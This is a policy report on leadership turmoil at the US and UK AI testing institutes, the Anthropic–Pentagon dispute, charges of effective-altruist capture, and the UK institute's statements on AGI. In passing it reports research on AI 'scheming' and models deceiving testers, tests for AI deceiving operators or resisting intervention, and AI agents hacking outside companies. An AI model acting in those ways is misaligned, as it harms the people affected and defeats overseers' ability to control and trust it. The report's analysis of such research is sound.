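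More importantly, the two accounts also differ on who made the decision. Mitchell's sources named the Commerce Department, and the Post named the White House. Both could be right if the White House told the department to find someone else. Commerce officials would then have had good reason to present the change as their own. In their public statement, they praised Fall's "scientific leadership" but did not explain what was wrong with Burns.

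Part of the Post's account is odd, because Burns's LinkedIn profile openly listed him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff from December 2024. Commerce officials presumably knew this when they chose him. Either they did not consult the White House properly, or someone at the White House knew and a more senior person objected later.

None of these accounts attributes Burns's removal to effective altruism. The Post blamed his employment at Anthropic, the Commerce Department gave no reason, and Khanna wrote that many people suspected hostility to Anthropic. An official who disliked effective altruism might have seen little difference between the movement and the company. On 17 April, less than a week before Mitchell's story, the Washington Examiner had linked Biden's AI advisers to a non-profit whose funder was a major investor in Anthropic, but there is no evidence that the Examiner's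 story influenced the decision.

Conflict of interest was also a reasonable objection to Burns, though nobody in the government seems to have raised it publicly. CAISI's director oversees tests of models from Anthropic and its competitors, and Burns had come almost directly from Anthropic. The usual remedy is to sell any shares in a former employer and stay out of decisions about it. Hogarth sold his Anthropic shares when he chaired the British taskforce. But a director who stayed out of every decision about Anthropic would have missed a large part of the institute's work.

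That argument would apply to a recent employee of any leading AI company, but the reported objection was only to Anthropic. No one seems to have objected to Burns's earlier job at OpenAI.

### What was the quarrel with Anthropic about?

The dispute began with a military contract. Anthropic had been the first AI company to get its technology into the government's classified systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon wanted Claude, Anthropic's model, available for "any lawful use", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

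On 27 February 2026 Trump announced that the government would cancel the contract. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the same day that he would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and his department did so on 5 March. The label kept the company's products out of the department and out of defence contracts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. Anthropic went to court. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that the government normally reserves the label for foreign adversaries, and that the White House had considered an executive order against the company.

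Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that someone might subvert Anthropic's models and cause sabotage during a military operation. Officials who believed this would have been alarmed that a former Anthropic employee was in charge of testing AI for national security risks. But the administration did not act on this fear consistently. In the week of Burns's removal, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company had limited it to about 40 organisations.

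Trump's allies had disliked Anthropic since at least the autumn of 2025, partly because it presented itself as more concerned about safety than its competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of using "fearmongering" to manipulate the government. So the quarrel was partly about Anthropic's warnings about AI even before the contract talks failed, and hostility to the company is hard to separate from hostility to its views.

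The quarrel soon involved CAISI. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over fears about their hacking abilities, and the company took them offline. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks. Mitchell later reported that, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested the company's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

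A White House official called the Pentagon dispute "completely unrelated" to the June one, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), but complained that Anthropic had communicated badly in both. If Burns had still been in charge in June, Anthropic, his former employer, would have been defending itself with his staff's findings. Opponents could easily have dismissed those findings, even if he had stayed out of the tests. That risk is the best argument for choosing someone else, though officials could not have known in April that the June dispute would happen.

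### Why did Chris Fall leave?

Fall was a much more conventional choice. He had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House science office before running the Energy Department's Office of Science in the second half of Trump's first term. He then spent nearly four years as vice-president for applied sciences at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research. The reports on his appointment mention no tie to Anthropic or to effective altruism.

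By June, Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick dealt with foreign governments, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, NIST's new director, had been reviewing candidates to replace Fall for several weeks.

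This explanation is possible but not very convincing. In April the department announced Fall as "the next Director" and did not describe him as temporary in its statements to reporters. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, took office only on 30 June, so he would have had to start looking for Fall's replacement almost immediately.

In the same letter, Khanna wrote that Fall had resigned and then cited "public reporting" that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Fall and Burns. He asked Lutnick to justify the removals by 1 September. Axios and the Daily Signal both reported that Fall had resigned. Fall may have been told to resign, but nothing public establishes this.

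Fall may also have had less power than his title suggested. In June the White House reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing its test results. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter that praised the centre's experts as a trusted resource for American companies. He addressed it to the White House's director of science and technology policy, Michael Kratsios, and its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick, whose department contained CAISI, only got a copy. Budd evidently thought the White House was making the important decisions by then.

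Fall's departure makes it harder to blame the institute's troubles on anyone's past ties. He was a veteran of Trump's first term, chosen to replace a director whose background the administration apparently distrusted, and he left too. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted him as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, though it named only Fall and Burns.

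Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST. In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. The Associated Press found in November that the centre still had none, and no announcement had appeared by early December.

### Who oversees the institute now?

While the post stayed empty, The Information reported on 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. It cited a White House official as saying that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. The report did not name the three, according to Reuters' summary, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

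A senior Commerce official told The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, the month Burns left. It is unclear which came first, or whether they were related. If the date is right, Fall shared control with the White House for most or all of his time as director.

The two former officials who told the Associated Press in November about an informal reporting arrangement with a White House office spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked at the centre. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the arrangement. The former officials' account is fairly credible because it broadly matches what a serving White House official had told The Information, although The Information's October report described staff moving rather than an informal arrangement.

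Critics of the arrangement feared that officials would mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions, according to an AP story carried by ABC News. The AP did not report that anyone had changed a finding.

An informal arrangement makes this kind of interference harder to detect. If the law or a published order put CAISSI under a White House office, Congress would know whom to question about a missing report. When staff formally work for the Commerce Department but take instructions from someone else, each side can say the other made the decision.

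Supporters reasonably hope that such a small centre will get more money and prominence. Its test results are of little use if nobody with power reads them, and the White House was already making the main decisions about AI. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

There was turnover at the White House too, where Cairncross lost his job on 19 November. Two sources called his departure amicable, but two White House officials said that Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, had pushed him out, and one of them said Cairncross lacked "strong cyber credentials". *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) identified Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as his replacement, at least in an acting capacity.

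Susie Wiles, Miller's predecessor, had also coordinated the many departments involved in AI policy for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. The centre's staff had therefore moved towards the White House shortly before the White House lost two of the people directing its AI policy.

### How did officials turn on effective altruism?

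Sacks had attacked the movement's donors well before Burns's removal. In November 2025 he argued on X that public distrust of AI was manufactured, and blamed "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy (Fortune, 2025). He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had documented hundreds of groups seeking strict rules or a halt to advanced AI, and had traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy replied that it funded "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and benefits.

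Sacks also pointed to a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll doesn't show that donors caused the difference, because the two countries also have different media, politics and recent economic histories. Americans could be worried about their jobs regardless of what Open Philanthropy funded.

In September 2026 the attacks became a government campaign. In the middle of the month, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) posted its slogan against effective altruism and promised that the country would remain "AI DOMINANT". Michael called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". According to Forlini, Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission".

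Hegseth's complaint describes Anthropic's refusal to drop its two exceptions much better than it describes effective altruism, a charitable movement much of which works on malaria or animal welfare. Hegseth and Michael had both taken part in the dispute over that refusal, so the campaign seems to be at least partly a continuation of it.

A political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House wrote a memo, which circulated there that month, claiming that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, among the people who had built the movement's network, and called their connections "The Anthropic knot". The adviser also accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living".

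Some effective altruists do care about shrimp, which they think may be able to suffer and which people farm in enormous numbers. The memo also mentioned abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but did not directly tie any of these to Amodei.

Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can in Oxford, so it is wrong to call Dario Amodei a founder of effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not "identify with that terminology", and her brother has said he is not a member, Axios reported. But Anthropic's denials leave out the siblings' close ties to Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. Dario used to advise it, and Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who once ran it.

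Trump's allies concentrated their campaign on Amodei, although Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all called for slower AI development after AI agents hacked outside companies. Sources told Axios that Amodei's politics made him an easy target. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

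The movement also had critics outside Trump's camp. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous. Like many of the campaign's supporters in the industry, the donor had a financial reason to dislike calls for caution.

Forlini saw the campaign as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. If so, it had not obviously worked. A Politico poll from around that time found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini suggested that hostility to AI had grown since the campaign began, but a single poll cannot show a trend, and any increase could also reflect news of the hacking incidents. The poll does show that the fear, which officials were attributing to a fringe movement, was common among Americans, most of whom have no connection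 to effective altruism.

### How does this compare with 2024?

The 2024 dispute over Paul Christiano was also about whether someone's background made them unfit to test AI for the government. Critics objected to Christiano because of his philosophy, but to Burns because of his employer.

| | Christiano, 2024 | Burns, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Head of AI safety | Director |
| Who reportedly objected | NIST staff | The White House |
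| Tie at issue | Effective altruism and longtermism | Employment at Anthropic |
| Evidence for the tie | His own public statements | His employment record |
| Evidence for the objection | Anonymous sources in VentureBeat | The Washington Post's report |
| Result | He got the job and was still an adviser in September 2026 | He was out within days |

The results differed mainly because the later objectors had more power. NIST's scientists could complain or resign, but they could not stop Raimondo from appointing Christiano. Two years later the reported objection came from the White House, and the Commerce Department could hardly keep a director whom the president's staff did not want.

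The 2024 objection was also easier to answer, because Christiano could publish his tests for others to repeat. Burns could not change where he had worked, and he left too soon for anyone to judge his conduct in the job. The reports described no wrongdoing by either man.

Christiano's later career is the best evidence that effective altruism did not disqualify someone from working at the institute under Trump. He had openly supported the movement and had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until April 2024, yet he was still an adviser in the month when the Department of War posted its slogan. His case is an imperfect comparison with a director's, because an adviser attracts less attention and he had joined the institute long before the quarrel with Anthropic. Officials may not have looked at his past.

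Congress, meanwhile, had become friendlier to the institute. In December 2023 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, signed the House Science Committee's letter criticising the quality of AI safety research. Hansen reported that by spring 2026 Obernolte wanted to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST by law. A legislator who thinks the field lacks rigour has good reason to want a government laboratory that can supply it, so the two positions are compatible.

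A rule against former Anthropic employees would shrink the already small pool of experts such a laboratory could hire. Extending it to anyone with ties to effective altruism would also exclude many of the independent testers. Fall's appointment showed that the government could find an experienced science administrator with neither tie, but testing would still require people who had worked closely with frontier models.

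## Do ties to effective altruism amount to capture?

Ties to effective altruism do not by themselves amount to capture. Capture means that an outside group shifts a public body's decisions towards its own interests or outlook, and a grant or a former job does not show that this happened. Critics of the two institutes conflated four complaints that need different evidence: a financial conflict of interest, capture by industry, the dominance of one school of thought, and guilt by association.

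### What would prove each charge?

An official has a financial conflict of interest when their public duties give them power over something that could make or lose them money. Share registers, contracts and grant records can prove it. The conflict exists before any decision, so there is no need to show that the official behaved badly. The usual remedy is to sell the shares or stay out of the decision. A seat on a company's board or trust can create a similar conflict of loyalty, even if the official has no money at stake.

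Capture by industry is much harder to prove, because an investigator would need to find a harmful decision and trace it to a company's influence. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. By this definition, a company has not captured officials if it persuades them to adopt a good rule, or if it lobbies for a bad one and fails.

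The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, cited in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), describes capture more broadly, as the process through which "special interests" affect what the state does. A charitable foundation could be a special interest, so effective altruists could capture an agency in this sense even if no company gained. But this definition is so broad that it could also cover the trade unions and human rights groups that wrote to Sunak before Bletchley.

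One school of thought dominates a public body when most of its experts share the same assumptions, so that nobody notices a mistake in them. This can happen without money or bad intentions. Wei and colleagues describe a similar problem, "cultural capture", in which shared backgrounds, friendships or respect for someone's status make officials more receptive to an industry. Evidence of such dominance would be a record of whom the body hired, consulted and cited, along with signs that the narrow range of views affected its work, such as a serious objection that nobody there considered.

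An accuser commits the fallacy of guilt by association by inferring bad judgement or bad behaviour from an official's ties without citing a decision, a statement or a test result.

### How do the four cases come out?

| Case | Financial conflict | Capture by industry | One school of thought | Guilt by association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford | Clear in 2026, weaker in 2023 | Not shown | No documented tie to effective altruism | Partly, in the claim about "Google money" |
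| Christiano | Unanswered questions in London; a conflict of loyalty in Washington, which he removed | Not shown | The best-supported of the four | Yes, where critics cited only his beliefs |
| Planned RAND grant | No personal one shown; its head was an Anthropic trustee | Not shown, and no grant has come to light | Plausible | Little in the committee's letter, more in the press |
| Burns | Plausible, as a recent Anthropic employee | No evidence, and he left within days | Nobody seems to have raised it | Yes, in the reported objection |

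Nobody has traced a harmful decision by either institute to a company's influence, so none of the four cases meets the test for industry capture. Clifford's case offered the best opportunity for such influence, since he helped to shape a summit that ended without binding rules. But governments and researchers had their own reasons to like the summit's agenda, and no document shows that a company chose it. His conflict of interest in 2026 is much easier to establish, because he worked for Anthropic while chairing a public funder of AI research.

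The charges against Christiano were the most complicated. His beliefs were well documented and he helped decide which dangers the US institute tested for, so it was fair to ask who would check his judgement. However, the reported fear that he would compromise NIST's objectivity was not supported by any example of a biased test.

The House Science Committee made a better criticism of the planned RAND grant. It asked about competition and standards of evidence, questions that NIST could have answered and that would apply to any recipient. Without a competition, NIST would have had no systematic way to compare RAND's approach with those of researchers who started from different assumptions.

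Burns may have had a real conflict of interest, even if the argument against him was poor. If officials were worried about conflicts in general, they should also have objected to his earlier job at OpenAI.

### Can a whole field make the same mistake?

The charge that one school of thought dominates is the most serious, because it could be true even if everyone involved is honest. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace its foundations to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk. They examined its online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

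These activities reinforce one another. A student might discover AI risk in a reading group, get advice from an effective altruist careers organisation, win a prize funded by the movement's donors, and publish on a forum whose readers took the same route. Each step is harmless, but by the end most of the people judging the student's work share the assumptions that brought the student into the field.

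According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, safety researchers often skip academic peer review because even fast conferences take about three months. Many publish on the online forum LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where new members must win the trust of existing ones and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, and Christiano is married to one of its senior AI advisers. The article warns that in such a bubble "groupthink may be mistaken for truth". Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, so the criticism can't be dismissed as outside hostility.

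The article gives the example of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. Some critics have compared this work to the ape language research of 50 years ago, when confirmation bias misled researchers. They pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers reporting such behaviour, and that those authors already expected very powerful AI soon.

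Five reports warning that a model can deceive its testers are strong evidence if independent teams wrote them using different methods, but little better than one report if all five teams borrowed the same flawed test from the same forum. A government that hired two of those teams and consulted the other three would think itself well informed while repeating their mistake with official authority. The British taskforce ran this risk in 2023, when all four of its first partners that specialised in catastrophic risks had ties to effective altruism's funders or institutions.

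AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies how automated systems affect people, thinks effective altruism's way of reasoning is itself biased. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) criticises the movement's "illusion of neutrality". Dignity and justice are hard to express as numbers, and they tend to drop out of a calculation that multiplies probabilities by future lives. Concentrating on human extinction still looks impartial because everyone opposes it.

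Loi and colleagues also suspect that longtermists neglect complicated routes to disaster. For example, human rights abuses might weaken democracies, which might fail to cooperate against an existential threat as a result. They acknowledge that this suspicion needs empirical research.

Loi and colleagues are less convincing about money. They argue that existential risk is a convenient subject for AI companies because their profits are safe if AI stays controllable, and profits won't matter if it doesn't. Yet many people who fear catastrophe want licences, compulsory tests or a pause in development, all of which would cost companies money now. Loi and colleagues also cite an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow who joined Senator Heinrich's office in 2022, before Heinrich became one of the Senate's leaders on AI. The placement shows that the movement had access to an important office, but they do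 not identify anything in Heinrich's policies that the fellow changed.

A more careful version of the argument about money is that sincere people can still serve an industry's interests. It comes from the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation, named after American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers for profit. The R Street Institute, a think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed described a similar tactic, in which companies support people who sincerely hold convenient views, so they don't need to pay anyone to change their mind.

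The theory also requires bootleggers, meaning companies that support regulation because they would profit from it, but Wei and colleagues found little sign of them. The researchers held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, just before the dispute over Christiano. Most of the experts feared that companies would win weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured.

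The accusation of capture can itself be a lobbying tactic. The forum post *Reverse regulatory capture* describes companies that complain of capture in order to block regulation, and Wei and colleagues also doubted that some companies making the accusation were sincere.

### What is the best defence of the institutes?

A government that wanted to test frontier models for loss of control in 2023 had to rely mainly on AI companies and on people close to effective altruism, because there were few other people to hire. Safety researchers had worked almost alone for close to a decade, according to Transformer, and until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", as Krueger put it. Excluding the movement would have made the government depend even more on the companies and increased the risk of capture by industry.

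A belief is also different from a financial interest. An official can remove a financial conflict by selling shares but can't discard an opinion the same way, and anyone who knows enough to test AI will have opinions about its dangers. A rule against appointing people who think catastrophe is likely would be unfair unless it also excluded those who have publicly dismissed the idea. A better remedy is to appoint people who disagree with each other and to publish the tests.

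Defenders can also argue that a claim about AI should be judged on its evidence, whoever makes it. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) responds to critics who dismiss existential risk, including a Nature editorial that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. It also mentions a Washington Post article in which critics said such claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". That comparison might describe the people who believe the claims, but it isn't evidence for or against the claims themselves.

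Wei and colleagues, who warn about industry's influence over AI policy, did their study at RAND with gifts from RAND's supporters. Anyone who rejects RAND's work on biological weapons because of its donors should, to be consistent, also reject this study. It makes more sense to read both and look for flaws. Wei and colleagues, for example, interviewed a small, non-random group of experts and deliberately left out influence by groups other than industry, so their finding that most experts saw no capture is little evidence either way about effective altruism.

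This defence works only if someone independent can check the evidence. In 2023 few people had the skills to run the tests or find mistakes in them, and many of those people belonged to the same community. They do disagree about methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) "misguided", and blamed it partly on grantmakers. But researchers who disagree about methods may still share a belief that catastrophe is likely, so the institutes also need to hear from people who doubt it.

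### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Much of the objection to the movement's influence depends on the idea that attention is limited, so warnings about extinction make people care less about biased or abusive AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

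One group of participants read five news headlines, with opening sentences, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various dangers. The table gives the average change in ratings that Hoes and Gilardi attributed to the existential-threat headlines.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
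|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | Not measured | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | Not measured | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

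Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many, a few will appear true by chance, so the table's labels reflect a correction for multiple tests.

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. In February, the headlines raised concern about both. Whichever headlines people saw, they thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

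The 0.42-point drop in May is the only result that clearly fits the distraction theory. It narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. But half of May's participants were British and all of June's were American, so the experiments do not rule out an effect in Britain.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind could not settle the argument about the institutes. A person can worry about two things at once, but a researcher assigned to loss of control can't also study welfare algorithms that week. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

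The claim about institutions also needs evidence of cause and effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of existential risk caused the hype and investment that critics blame on it. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the fear. Similarly, the release of powerful chatbots might explain why governments began to study frontier models, regardless of who was advising them.

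### Who moved from government to AI companies?

Sunak, who launched the UK institute, became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. Former ministers must ask the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) about new jobs. In its advice to Sunak, *Business Appointment Application* (2025), ACOBA found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in expectation of the job. The Cabinet Office knew of no decisions he had made that were specific to Anthropic. He had never met the company one to one, and his only recorded meeting with it, in May 2023, included its competitors.

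ACOBA still saw risks. Sunak had introduced policies that "could be seen as beneficial to a company such as Anthropic", and people might think the company was buying access to ministers. It told him not to use privileged information, and set further conditions for two years after he left office:

- no lobbying of the British government for Anthropic, and no starting contact with it on the company's behalf
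- no advice on bids or contracts connected with the government
- work only on strategy, economics and geopolitics that did not conflict with his time as prime minister

The two-year limits ran out in July 2026. Sunak said he would give his pay to The Richmond Project, a charity he set up with his wife. His pledge weakens any suspicion that he wanted the money, but it would not make his contacts less useful to Anthropic.

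Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, also went to Anthropic after leaving government in 2025, to lead its work on socially beneficial uses of AI. Her move raises the question of capture more directly than Sunak's, because she had run a body that tested the company's models. Taking such a job is weak evidence that an official favoured the company while in government. But officials who hope to work for a company have a reason not to annoy it, which is why governments restrict such moves.

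Wei and colleagues describe a case with a much clearer link to policy. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Nothing similar has emerged about Sunak or Kelly.

Moves between government and industry are fairly common. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 ways in which companies influence regulation and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found ten cases of such moves: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the cases, an official also held a stake in a company while in office.

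Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are illustrations and don't measure how often capture happens. They took a quarter of their articles from a collection made by experts already interested in capture. Before discussing their differences, the two readers of each article had identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles.

The moves to Anthropic do not clearly add to the evidence of effective altruism's reach. The company's founders had close ties to Open Philanthropy, but Clifford, who also went there, had no documented tie to the movement, and ACOBA did not mention one for Sunak. Any large AI company would have wanted their knowledge of government.

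### What did the House of Lords say about conflicts of interest?

In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* called the danger of regulatory capture "real and growing" and asked for better governance and transparency at DSIT and the AI Safety Institute. The committee was mainly concerned with capture by industry. Some developers let anyone download their models and others keep them closed, and each side wanted rules that favoured its own approach.

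The committee also questioned how the government appointed expert advisers. It warned that even the perception of a conflict of interest undermines confidence, according to Computer Weekly's *AI*. Another suggestion, according to Holyrood's *The puzzle of generative AI policymaking*, was to add ethicists and social scientists to the institute's advisers. This would do little about anyone's shareholdings, but it would help if the problem were that the institute's experts are too alike.

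Computer Weekly reported that the government replied on 2 May that everyone joining the institute's research unit had to declare any conflicts of interest. A private declaration lets managers deal with a conflict, but the public can't check whether they have. DSIT did not publish the terms of Hogarth's appointment until October, more than eight months after the committee's report.

The Lords did not share the movement's view of the future. They called concerns about existential risk, the safety researchers' most controversial view, "exaggerated", and thought the government had moved too far towards a narrow focus on safety. Yet they reached one of the researchers' main practical conclusions, that high-risk models should face mandatory safety tests. They also worried that nobody had agreed on warning signs for a catastrophe, which they defined as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens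 of billions in financial damage.

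## What has the UK institute said about AGI?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has said little about AGI but a good deal about loss of control. Its researchers mostly measure what existing AI systems can do. The clearest exception is a December 2025 report in which the institute called AGI "plausible" in the coming years but told readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

### What did it say in its first year?

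The institute's founding policy paper, from November 2023, made loss of control one of four subjects for early testing. DSIT wrote that as AI systems became more capable, autonomous and "goal-directed", human overseers might become unable to constrain them. The institute would test for abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving operators or adapting when people tried to intervene. DSIT's description of this risk did not use the term AGI.

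In the foreword, Michelle Donelan admitted that the existence of some risks was "contentious and polarising". She also quoted I.J. Good, who broke codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, on the value of sometimes taking science fiction seriously. The line comes from Good's 1965 paper on "ultraintelligent" machines, shortly after a remark about keeping such machines under control, so Donelan was alluding to superintelligence without naming it. But she promised that the institute would move the discussion from "the speculative and philosophical" towards evidence.

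In the third progress report, in February 2024, Hogarth mentioned AGI only in a recruit's biography. He called Geoffrey Irving an "AGI safety pioneer", known for debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge claims they could not easily check alone. When describing the institute's own tests, Hogarth wrote about "autonomous systems". He also included a welcoming statement from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic about AI catastrophe, who hoped the institute would bring "hard data" to a field full of speculation.

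The fourth report, from May 2024, is on the AI Security Institute's website and mentions neither AGI nor loss of control. Hogarth wrote instead about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for people. He thought they might improve a great deal by the end of 2025, and worried mainly that they would help criminals.

AISI returned to loss of control that August, when it announced that it would sketch safety cases for "more advanced models than exist today". A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The institute was also interested in forecasts, though it published other people's rather than its own. It paid Epoch AI, a research group, to interview AI researchers about when AI might automate their work.

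The institute has also dealt with disputed risks through the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio leads and the institute helps to run. DSIT planned the report as a summary of existing research, without new findings or policy recommendations. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN took part in the interim edition of May 2024, which Hogarth compared to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. More than 100 experts have contributed, according to *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). Bengio's fears about AI are well known, but he works with an advisory panel nominated by governments, and the interim edition set out where scientists disagreed.

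### Why did "safety" become "security"?

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. According to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), the new name came with a stronger focus on security, including national security.

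The name suited the Starmer government's plans for AI. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis addressed the cabinet in November 2024 and presented AI as a source of growth and a faster, more productive state. A year earlier, Hassabis had briefed Sunak on whether AI was an existential threat. In 2025 Kyle called AI a "£45bn jackpot" for the public sector. Ministers who wanted every department to adopt AI had a reason to prefer "security", which suggests protection from attackers, to "safety", which can suggest that the product itself is dangerous.

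A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained when Sunak was prime minister that the focus on safety was putting people off AI. Dunn does not link the complaint to the institute's later change of name.

The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from AISI's scope. AISI's founding document had promised tests for "biased outputs" and "systemic discrimination", so the government did drop a commitment, but AISI had done little publicly to fulfil it. None of the titles or summaries in its list of blog posts, which begins in February 2024, mentions bias or discrimination, even before the change.

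Dropping freedom of speech is stranger, because it was not among the subjects for testing in the founding paper. The government may have been reassuring people who saw AI safety as a cover for censorship, a charge Ted Cruz had made against RAND five months earlier. The institute continued to study AI's other effects on society, including political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots.

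AISI continued to discuss loss of control after the change. In March 2025, a month later, its *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* named the possibility of "developers losing control of highly intelligent AI systems" and warned that the gap was growing fast. *Our Research Agenda*, which AISI published in May, opens with AI's benefits for the economy and public services before turning to "serious security risks". But its priorities included keeping AI under human control, and the institute was putting more emphasis on technical solutions, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap*.

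The institute's alignment team was more direct when it explained its part of the agenda the next day. The team works on the problem of AI systems that pursue a seriously harmful course of action on their own, outside human control. It wrote that no known technical safeguard would be reliable past AGI. In making this claim, the team did not predict when or whether AGI would arrive. It used the claim to justify its plan to break the alignment problem into smaller, well-defined problems that specialists in established fields such as theoretical computer science could work on.

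The institute kept working on runaway AI after its name changed. By February 2026, the Alignment Project, which the institute runs with outside partners, had £27 million in funding and its first 60 research projects.

### What did it say about AGI in the Trends Report?

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. The institute wrote in the introduction that it was "plausible" that progress in the coming years would lead to abilities "widely acknowledged" as AGI, or to AI that was transformative in some other way. The glossary defines AGI as a potential future system that "matches or surpasses humans across most cognitive tasks". The Government Office for Science had used almost the same definition in its 2023 annex.

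The claim is so cautious that it is hard to test, since "plausible" has no probability attached and "the coming years" has no end date. The wording also adds a second standard, because people might widely acknowledge a system as AGI before it meets the glossary's definition, or still refuse to long after it does. A few lines later, the institute added that the report "should not be read as a forecast".

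In expert interviews that autumn, the institute's researchers had asked what stood in the way of AI that could automate "most cognitive labour". They did not use the term AGI, but the phrase is close to what many people mean by it.

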